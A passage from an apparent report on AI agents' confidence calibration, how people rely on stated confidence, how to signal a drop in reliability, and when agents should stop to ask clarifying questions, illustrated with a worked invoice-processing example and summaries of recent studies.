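Changing the prompt can help a little. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For two of the three models, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which is the more useful effect, but again the difference was not significant. For the GPT model, they fell by about the same amount on both. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past scores to past outcomes, did far better,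 with an ECE of 0.01.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a correction to the whole run. They computed 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how confidence changed between steps and how unstable it was within a step. A simple logistic model then turned the features into one probability of success for the finished run. These are results for the version that keeps only the most useful features, compared with stated confidence:

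| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the correction removed nearly all the calibration error but barely changed discrimination. The fitted confidence figures closely match how often the agent succeeds, but they are still little help in identifying which answers are wrong.

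The correction also transferred badly between unlike tasks. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.504. A correction fitted on seven benchmarks together transferred better, with an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks not among the seven. A correction fitted on GAIA itself had a higher ECE, 0.142, but discriminated better. An analyst who corrected the agent's figures using the first 200 digital invoices should expect the corrected figures to be less reliable at batch 21.

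Another approach is to train the agent itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on text games and simulated web shopping. The agent reported a confidence c at each step, and the training method labelled every step with the outcome of the whole run, Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The calibration part of the reward was:

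reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the agent states a confidence of c, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so honest reporting is the best policy whatever the chance of success. An agent with a 70% chance of success that reports 97% loses 0.27², or about 0.07, in expected reward.

Hathidara's training on recorded runs raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But in two of them, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence. Hathidara also trained on live runs of a household text game and applied a stricter test, using only the first three steps, where step number is no help. AUROC on this test rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 under four versions of the reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but Hathidara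 notes that much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. The training did not lower the agent's success rate at the game.

In the household game, the gain came from the agent getting better at predicting which tasks would fail. When it tried the same task several times, its confidence distinguished good attempts from bad ones no better than before, though a second game showed some improvement in the first few steps. The agent was still overconfident on steps in the highest confidence bin. Training of this kind might teach the invoice agent that it does worse on scans than on digital files, without teaching it which scans it has misread. That would be enough for the analyst to decide who should read the scans.

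*Divergent Paths* (2026) addresses the harder problem of distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Its method compares a run in progress with a few finished runs of that task whose outcomes are known. This suits tasks that an agent repeats many times, but not a one-off job with 400 invoices.

### When to check the agent's work

How accurate a confidence figure needs to be depends on the decision it serves. Suppose an undetected error on an invoice costs 40 minutes to put right later, and a check takes two minutes and catches every error. If p is the probability that the invoice is right, checking pays when:

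(1 − p) × 40 > 2, so p < 0.95

In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an undetected error. Digital invoices are exactly at this example's threshold of 95%, so the average cost is the same whether or not the analyst checks them. If checks caught only 90% of errors, the threshold would fall to 94.4%.

Now suppose the agent reports 97% confidence for every scan and is right 70% of the time. At 97%, the analyst expects to lose 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 minutes by skipping a check, which is less than the two minutes a check takes, so the analyst skips it. The actual expected loss is 0.30 × 40 = 12 minutes. Compared with checking every scan, the analyst loses ten minutes per scan on average, or more than 33 hours over 200 scans.

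| What the analyst does with the 200 scans | Checking | Undetected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the 97% and checks none | 0 min | 60 × 40 = 2,400 min | 2,400 min |
| Checks all of them | 400 min | 0 min | 400 min |
| Has better scores and checks the doubtful half | 200 min | 3 × 40 = 120 min | 320 min |

The last row assumes that the agent can sort the scans into 100 that it gets right 97% of the time and 100 that it gets right 43% of the time, and that it reports those figures. This gives an AUROC of 0.82 across the scans, close to the mean that Li and colleagues found at completion. Sorting the scans this way saves 80 minutes compared with checking them all, whereas believing the mistaken overall figure of 97% loses 2,000 minutes. In this job, an accurate overall confidence level therefore matters much more than ranking the scans.

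An error in an agent's stated confidence does harm only if it moves the figure across the threshold above which the analyst stops checking. If an agent reports 90% confidence on scans where it is right 70% of the time, it overstates its accuracy by 20 points, but the analyst still checks every scan because 90% is below the threshold.

The analyst can test the agent's stated 97% confidence by checking the first 20 scans. This takes 40 minutes, the same time lost to one undetected error. If the agent's real accuracy is 70% and errors are independent, three or more of the 20 will be wrong about 96% of the time. If it really is 97%, this will happen about 2% of the time. The analyst should check a similar sample from each new type of file. These checks test whether the stated figure is accurate, which is a separate question from how people react to it and when the agent should ask a question.

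### When the person knows something the system can't observe

Even perfectly calibrated figures may not be enough to decide who should do the work. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, by Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), analyses rules that delegate each case to either a person or a model. Let x be what the system can observe about a case and z what only the person knows. The best possible choice is to give the case to the person when:

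P(person is right | x, z) > model's confidence

A rule that has no access to z, what the person knows, must replace P(person is right | x, z) with P(person is right | x), which averages over the possible values of z. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this rule generally can't match the best choice. It matches only if, for each x, the person's chance of being right is on the same side of the model's confidence for every value of z.

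Suppose the analyst knows half of the suppliers well, but the agent has no record of which ones. The analyst gets 99% of invoices from familiar suppliers right and 81% of the rest, which keeps the average at 90%. For digital files, a rule that compares this average with the agent's 95% assigns all 200 to the agent, and 190 are processed correctly. If the analyst took the 100 from familiar suppliers, the total would be 99 + 95 = 194. For scans, knowing which suppliers are familiar would not change the choice, because 99% and 81% are both higher than the agent's 70%. Okamura and Yamada's comparison of P_auto with P_man also fails to account for such differences in accuracy whenever P_man is an average.

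Better calibration of the agent's confidence wouldn't recover the four lost invoices. The analyst could do so by overriding the rule or marking the familiar suppliers in the file so the rule can use this information.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the two predictions when the person has a lot of information that the system lacks. Suppose an invoice belongs to either March or April. The agent gives March 70%, and the analyst, who is right 90% of the time for either month, independently says April. The combined probability of April is:

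(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.79

The calculation assumes that, given the true month, the two judgements are independent. If both partners are reading the same smudged date, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. In an experiment where people and a classifier labelled the same photographs, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined predictions. It did produce the best combined predictions in an experiment on skin lesions, where the classifier had only the image and a simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion.

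The delegation result is a theorem, and the researchers didn't measure the size of the loss in real teams. They also assume that both partners are calibrated, which is hard to verify in practice. The formula leaves out the extra work of combining judgments, which requires the analyst to judge every invoice, including those they could have skipped by delegating.

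## Telling people that the system's confidence has changed

At batch 21 the invoice agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, and its stated confidence should fall too. An accurate confidence figure helps the analyst only if they notice the change and rely on the agent less, which people tend to be slow to do. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe several patterns that researchers have found in how trust develops. Trust at one moment strongly predicts trust at the next. People react more to a system's failures than to its successes. When a system's reliability is steady, they also adjust their trust less as they gain experience with it. Marusich and colleagues conclude that trust can lag well behind a change in the system, although most of the experiments they cite used systems with constant reliability.

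The invoices give an idea of what such a lag costs. Suppose the analyst learns the result of every invoice and judges the agent by the share it has got right so far. After 200 digital files and n scans, that share is:

(190 + 0.7n) ÷ (200 + n)

The estimate of the agent's accuracy stays above the analyst's own 90% until n reaches 50. The analyst therefore leaves five batches of scans to the agent, which gets 35 right where the analyst would have got 45. A good signal at batch 21 could prevent those ten extra errors. An analyst who reacts strongly to failures would stop relying on the agent sooner, but only if they see the misreadings.

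### A display that is always on

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continuous display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continual updates on its confidence. A briefing published by the US National Defense Industrial Association describes this as a trend display, which showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

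The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

The setting favoured a continuous display. Pilots watch their instruments throughout an approach, and they soon find out whether a response to icing has failed. The invoice analyst may be doing other work, and a misread total looks like any other until somebody compares it with the scan. The comparison group had only a fixed overall figure, so the experiment supports giving people up-to-date information, but a message at each change might have worked as well as a permanent display.

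Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (2014) proposed a fuller account of what such a display should contain. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, its current status and its plan.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it works under.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

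At batch 21, the analyst would learn from level 1 that the agent is now reading scans. Level 2 would add that three totals do not match their line items, and level 3 that about three invoices in ten are likely to be wrong. A falling confidence figure alone gives only part of level 3, and the analyst has to guess the cause.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan, and its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants worked with level 1 alone in one block of missions and with more levels added in others. Their performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. But each added level introduced a new kind of information,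 so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. The agent was also equally reliable in every block, so participants never had to notice a drop in reliability.

### A probability or an explanation

An interface can also attach information to each answer, such as a probability or a written explanation. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these in three studies with university students. In the first, 27 participants worked on visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. They chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either an explanation written by a language model or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the AI. They could revise their choice after each step. The explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and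 was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Mean confidence barely changed at the first step, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 at the second.

People's confidence in themselves mattered too. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who had given the lowest confidence rating switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had given the highest.

The other two studies compared separate groups of 20 people on ten problems each. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six of the ten problems.

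| | Visual puzzles, explanation | Visual puzzles, probabilities | LSAT, explanation | LSAT, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's answer when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Joint accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown explanations recovered from 13 of the AI's 80 errors, and people shown probabilities recovered from 30. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery than explanations. Its tests for recovery and accuracy had the same test statistic, which is unlikely for two different measures. The tests also included an artificial policy as one of the groups. This policy accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise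 used a participant's answer.

The August revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is more cautious. The difference in recovery across conditions has a p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Adding probabilities, explanations or heatmaps to the bare answer did not significantly improve accuracy either. Cohen and colleagues now present the artificial policy only as a reference point, because it reused the answers of the probability group. They had not calculated in advance how many participants they needed, and with 20 people in a group, even a large real difference could miss significance. The study does not establish that probabilities help people catch errors in such puzzles, though they may well do so.

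Joint accuracy on the LSAT questions was highest with an explanation, at 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when people saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% when they also saw probabilities. Recovery was also highest with explanations. However, the tests of LSAT recovery and accuracy are again reported with the same test statistic, so at least one of them is probably misreported.

Cohen and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. The first is that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The second is that the probabilities were more informative on the visual puzzles, where the AI often spread them over several options and people could see that it was uncertain. On the LSAT it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so people had no warning of the error. The second reason matters more for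 the invoices, because a displayed probability can't help the analyst find misread scans if they score as high as the others. The studies don't show how much each reason contributed, because the AI model and the task changed together.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found no benefit from explanations. Joint accuracy was 65.9% with AI advice alone, 65.5% when predicted outcomes were added, and 66.9% with an explanation based on the features of the case. People who saw predicted outcomes overrode 29.1% of wrong recommendations, compared with an average of 35.1% across the three conditions. Their joint accuracy stayed level, so they must have accepted more of the correct recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones.

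### Words of doubt

Most people who use a language model see no confidence figure and have to judge its certainty from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about the model's certainty is lost this way. Its 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions testing specialist knowledge, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

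The researchers also computed each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Estimates by people who had read the model's ordinary explanation scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of what the models' probabilities showed about which answers were doubtful.

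In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" at the start of an answer. Readers' confidence closely matched how sure the model said it was. Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones (for GPT-3.5, the medians were 115 and 34 words). The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

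Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This simulates an interface that matches its wording to the model's confidence. No participant used such an interface throughout the experiment, so they had no chance to learn that the wording was dependable.

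Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a scripted AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice was right on half the puzzles. When the label fitted the advice (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over their first answers. When the label was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, because participants followed wrong advice that sounded confident and rejected right advice that sounded hesitant.

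Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but they judge each label against the outcome of a single puzzle, which is closer to testing for perfect discrimination. An agent that is right on 70% of scans and reports 70% confidence every time has perfect confidence calibration. If it labelled every scan "slightly confident", the label would still fail their test on the seven scans out of ten that the agent got right. A gain of 20 points is therefore closer to a best case than to what a real agent's labels would bring. Some of the difference may also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same advice and label for each puzzle.

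### Why clearer confidence may not improve the result

In the subset where Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. Participants were better at recognising doubtful answers but could not replace them with better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

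Okamura and Yamada's comparison of the system's probability of success (P_auto) with the person's (P_man) explains this null result. A warning improves accuracy when it leads the person to take over a task they do better than the system. If the person would do worse, the warning can only make them uneasy or lead them to discard a good answer.

A broad review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), had already found a similar pattern. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall.

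Most of that evidence predates current language models, and the later experiments only partly fit it. On the LSAT questions, people given explanations got 72.5% right, while the AI alone got 60%. But the study had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show that people and the AI did better together than either did alone. On the visual puzzles, people working unaided got 24.6% right, and people who saw probabilities got 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

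The invoice job includes both cases. The analyst does better than the agent on scans, so a warning there can prompt a change that improves the result. On digital files, where the agent does better, frequent expressions of doubt would tempt the analyst to overrule it. Expressing doubt in the same way throughout the job would waste effort in the first half and might do harm. The signal should therefore be prominent for scans and unobtrusive for digital files.

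### What people infer from speed

People also read confidence into behaviour that nobody designed as a signal. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident each had seemed. They rated faster choices as more confident. They also rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46, although the same rules generated both agents' accuracy and response times.

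The gap remained when the researchers called the robot "a computer algorithm". It also remained, but was smaller, when they replaced the images with general-knowledge questions. It was widest at the start and shrank as people watched. A final experiment changed what participants believed about an agent's ability, and their ratings of its confidence changed accordingly. These impressions also affect reliance. When 52 participants could revise their choices after receiving advice, they did so more often if the advice came from an algorithm than if it came from a person.

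A slow answer could come across as hesitant, careful or both. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a study of 240 people in which those who waited 9 or 20 seconds for an AI system's response found it more thoughtful and more useful than those who waited 2 seconds, even though the content was the same. This result and Colombatto and Fleming's can both be true, since Colombatto and Fleming asked how sure a choice seemed, while this study asked how much care had gone into a response.

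In either case, the agent's speed in processing invoices is a poor guide to its confidence. If it reads a scan as quickly as a digital file, the analyst may assume it is just as sure of the result. The starting agreement already requires the agent to announce a new file type explicitly. These findings add a reason for that rule, because without a message the analyst will judge the agent's confidence from something else, such as its speed.

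### A message only when something changes

Instead of giving constant information, a system can show a message when the person needs to act. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. Their 16 participants, all engineers and scientists at one research laboratory, worked with two image classifiers that each labelled 80% of the images correctly. For each of 50 images, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. One classifier's message depended on the probability it assigned to its chosen label. The other's depended on a second neural network trained to predict when the label would be wrong.

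These are the results for the first eight participants:

| Average per session of 50 images | Requests based on label probability | Requests based on learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times the person stepped in unnecessarily | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Joint accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Better requests reduced both kinds of mistake, as calibrated reliance should. Reported trust also rose, by about 34% in this group and 52% in the second group of eight. Warmsley and colleagues treat that rise as a by-product, because higher trust alone could lead to overreliance later.

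The gain came from better self-assessment, because the classifiers were equally accurate and the form of the message stayed the same. The experiment does not show whether a message works better than a display, because one of the two messages appeared for every image and participants also saw a confidence figure after each answer. The pictures showed clear single objects such as cars and birds, which most people could label correctly. The joint accuracy of 95% is therefore evidence that people stepped in at the right moments, but it is little evidence of whether the pair could beat a person working alone.

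A message at the moment of change takes less of the analyst's time than a confidence figure on every invoice. If the analyst takes five seconds to read a figure, reading one for each of the 400 invoices takes 33 minutes, while a message at batch 21 takes about one minute. But a person can miss a single message, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. An agent can also repeat a cue when the person's behaviour shows that the first one had no effect, an approach Okamura and Yamada develop in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*.

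### The signal for the first scans

When the work moves from digital files to scans, the best choice is a message that stays on the screen until the analyst acknowledges it, followed by a short status line that remains in view. The message alerts the analyst to a change they aren't looking for. Like the pilots' display, the status line shows which figure now applies, even to an analyst returning from lunch at batch 24. Nobody has tested this combination against a continuous display on a job like this one, so the choice rests on the separate pieces of evidence and the drawbacks of each option.

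The wording needs care, because at batch 21 the agent has no track record on scans. A precise "70%" at that moment would be a guess. The first message should withdraw the old figure and give the reason:

"Scans start at batch 21. The 95% success rate comes from digital files and may not hold for scans. Three totals in this batch do not match their line items."

Once the analyst has checked the first 20 scans, a second message can give a number. If the results match the true rate, it would read:

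"14 of the first 20 scans were right. Expect about three errors in every ten."

Fregosi and colleagues chose words over percentages because people disagree about what a percentage means. They note that some researchers have called 75% high and others have called it medium. Words are a reasonable choice for a puzzle, but they would work badly for the analyst, who has to compare the agent's success rate with their own rate of 90% and can't do that with a phrase like "slightly confident".

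The explanation is deliberately short. It contains one fact that the analyst can check against the scans in a minute, and no argument that the agent's answers are right. A longer account of how the agent reads smudged digits would probably raise the analyst's confidence, as long explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, without showing which scans the agent had misread.

A separate confidence figure beside each scan is useful only if the figures vary. Repeating the same 70% beside all 200 scans adds nothing to the status line. If the agent can distinguish doubtful scans from safe ones, the analyst can use the individual figures to decide which scans to check first.

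## When the AI system should stop and ask

At batch 21 the agent sends a message because it knows something the analyst doesn't, but at other times it needs a fact that only the analyst has. Suppose the instructions say to put each invoice in an accounting period "by date", but every invoice has both an issue date and a delivery date. The agent can guess which date counts or ask the analyst for clarification, meaning information missing from the instructions. Asking interrupts the analyst's other work, but a wrong guess affects every batch until somebody notices.

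### What an answer is worth

The usual rule is to ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a collection of test tasks with missing information, count three costs: the interruption to the person, the delay while work waits, and the confidence that people lose in an agent that asks too much. For a simple guess, the rule has the same form as the earlier test for sending a message. The agent should ask when:

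chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > interruption + delay + lost patience

The left side assumes that the person knows the answer and that the agent then uses it correctly.

Suppose one in ten invoices lands in a different period depending on which date the agent uses, and correcting a wrong period takes five minutes, as before. A wrong guess at the start puts 40 invoices in the wrong period, and correcting them takes 200 minutes. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, asking saves up to 60 minutes of corrections on average, while the interruption takes five minutes of the analyst's time.

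The answer loses value as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put an upper limit on what remains:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of the information at point t in the run. C(t), which the paper calls commitment, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the work already depends on the missing information. The paper describes it as a share of the actions taken so far, but then C(t) could reach 1 at the very first action. The limit makes sense if C(t) is the share of the job's dependent work that the agent has already done. In the invoice job, that share rises evenly because every batch uses the date rule.

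| When the agent asks | C(t) | Value of the answer, at most | Asking can pay if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before batch 1 | 0 | 60 min | 2.5% |
| After batch 20 | 0.5 | 30 min | 5% |
| After batch 36 | 0.9 | 6 min | 25% |
| After batch 38 | 0.95 | 3 min | 50% |

The last column divides the five-minute interruption by the time a wrong guess could still waste, which gives the risk above which the agent should ask. Before batch 1, a rough estimate of that risk is enough, because 10% and 50% lead to the same decision. After batch 36, the agent needs a better estimate, because it should continue without asking at 20% but ask at 30%. Confidence signals partway through a task are weak, which is another reason to ask early.

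The limit also assumes that finished work can't be undone. The agent's entries are only drafts, so a late answer can also help correct earlier ones. If the analyst would otherwise never find the invoices entered in the wrong period, a question after batch 36 is worth more than six minutes because it also reveals those errors.

While it waits for an answer, the agent can keep working by reading the supplier, the amount and both dates, and leaving the period blank. If it had to fill in the period straight away, guessing would add an expected 1.5 minutes of corrections per batch (a 30% chance that one invoice needs five minutes). In that case, the agent should hold a batch back only if the delay would lose less time than the expected corrections.

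### How quickly answers lose their value

Gulati and colleagues measured this decline by controlling when an agent received the missing information. They took 84 task variants from Pu and colleagues, who had removed details from complete instructions. Some variants lacked part of the goal (what to produce), others an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or the context. The agent couldn't ask questions, but a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the usual length of the task. In two comparison conditions, the agent either had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing part. With three attempts per condition, this came to more than 6,000 runs.

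The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work in a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro involves changes to real code. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, where a case is one task variant paired with one model.

| Missing information | Cases | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
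|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 65 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
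| Input, TheAgentCompany | 50 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message about the goal nearly doubled success, from 0.40 to 0.78, when it came early, but brought no gain once 70% of the run was over. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models chose the wrong format unless told which to use. When the message came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. By 90% of the run, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

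Gulati and colleagues conclude that goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while input information keeps its value until about halfway. They expected this difference because the goal shapes every later action, whereas an agent can often find a data source by looking around. But the evidence for the difference comes mainly from one benchmark, MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information still helped at 90% of the run, and on TheAgentCompany it made no reliable difference at any point. Even on MCP-Atlas, the evidence about inputs is weak, since success at the halfway mark was 0.36 with the information and 0.33 without it, a difference of about one case out of 28.

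The paper's results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs or constraints always beat no information. The clearest drop below the baseline is for inputs provided 90% of the way through MCP-Atlas runs, and it amounts to about two cases. The only statistically significant gains were for goals and constraints, in tasks that agents consistently failed without the missing detail. Those gains lasted until 30% of the run. There is therefore good evidence that earlier clarification is better, but not for the exact time windows.

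### What agents do when they can ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 100 office-task sessions each. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The researchers say that no model asked at the best time. That is fair for questions about goals if the best time is the first tenth of the run, but by their own account GPT-5.2 asked early enough for questions about inputs. The comparison is also weak because the early window for goals comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information hardly mattered. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked later and less often.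 Claude might have asked better questions, or some other difference between the models might explain the result.

Pu and colleagues found that on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both succeeded 32 percentage points more often when they could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt, and Claude about 0.8. But asking less is not always better. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

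A sentence about the user's time changed how often an agent asked. Pu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 attempts per version:

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
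| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Asking more questions brings diminishing returns. Going from the first row to the second takes 62 more questions and adds 6.6 points, while going from the second to the last takes 80 more and adds 2.3. These results come from one model with a simulated user who always replied, but they suggest an easy step for the invoice pair. The analyst can state in the starting agreement how disruptive an interruption is.

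Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase in an instruction, such as "the file", could do more damage than leaving the detail out, because agents confidently assumed what the phrase meant but sometimes noticed when the detail was missing. An instruction to use "the usual cut-off date" may therefore be riskier than one that doesn't mention a cut-off date.

### Noticing that something is missing

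An agent can apply the rule only to a gap it has noticed. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half of them code changes and half database queries. Human annotators built three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps were missing values, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous phrases or contradictions, such as a query about schools in northern California that named schools in the south.

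The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that gave the missing detail if the question was about a real gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that agents passed at most 5% of the time without help, so agents almost never passed without asking.

Their score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are about a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about:

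Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks about everything gets a low Ask-F1 score. If it finds four of five gaps with 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| Model | Queries: full information | Queries: must decide whether to ask | Ask-F1 | Code: full information | Code: must decide whether to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
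| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 22% | 67% | 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 32% | 67% | 1% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 45% | 85% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 58% | 69% | 9% | 30% |

Across both kinds of task, Trinh and colleagues report success rates of 75–89% when agents had full information and 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, as Claude did on queries, would find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time, assuming the gaps are independent. The success rates therefore make agents seem worse at noticing individual gaps than they are. Even so, no model found more than 37% of the gaps in the code tasks.

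Ask-F1 also predicts task success only loosely. On code, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest success rate, because it asked many irrelevant questions, which lower Ask-F1 but don't make a task fail.

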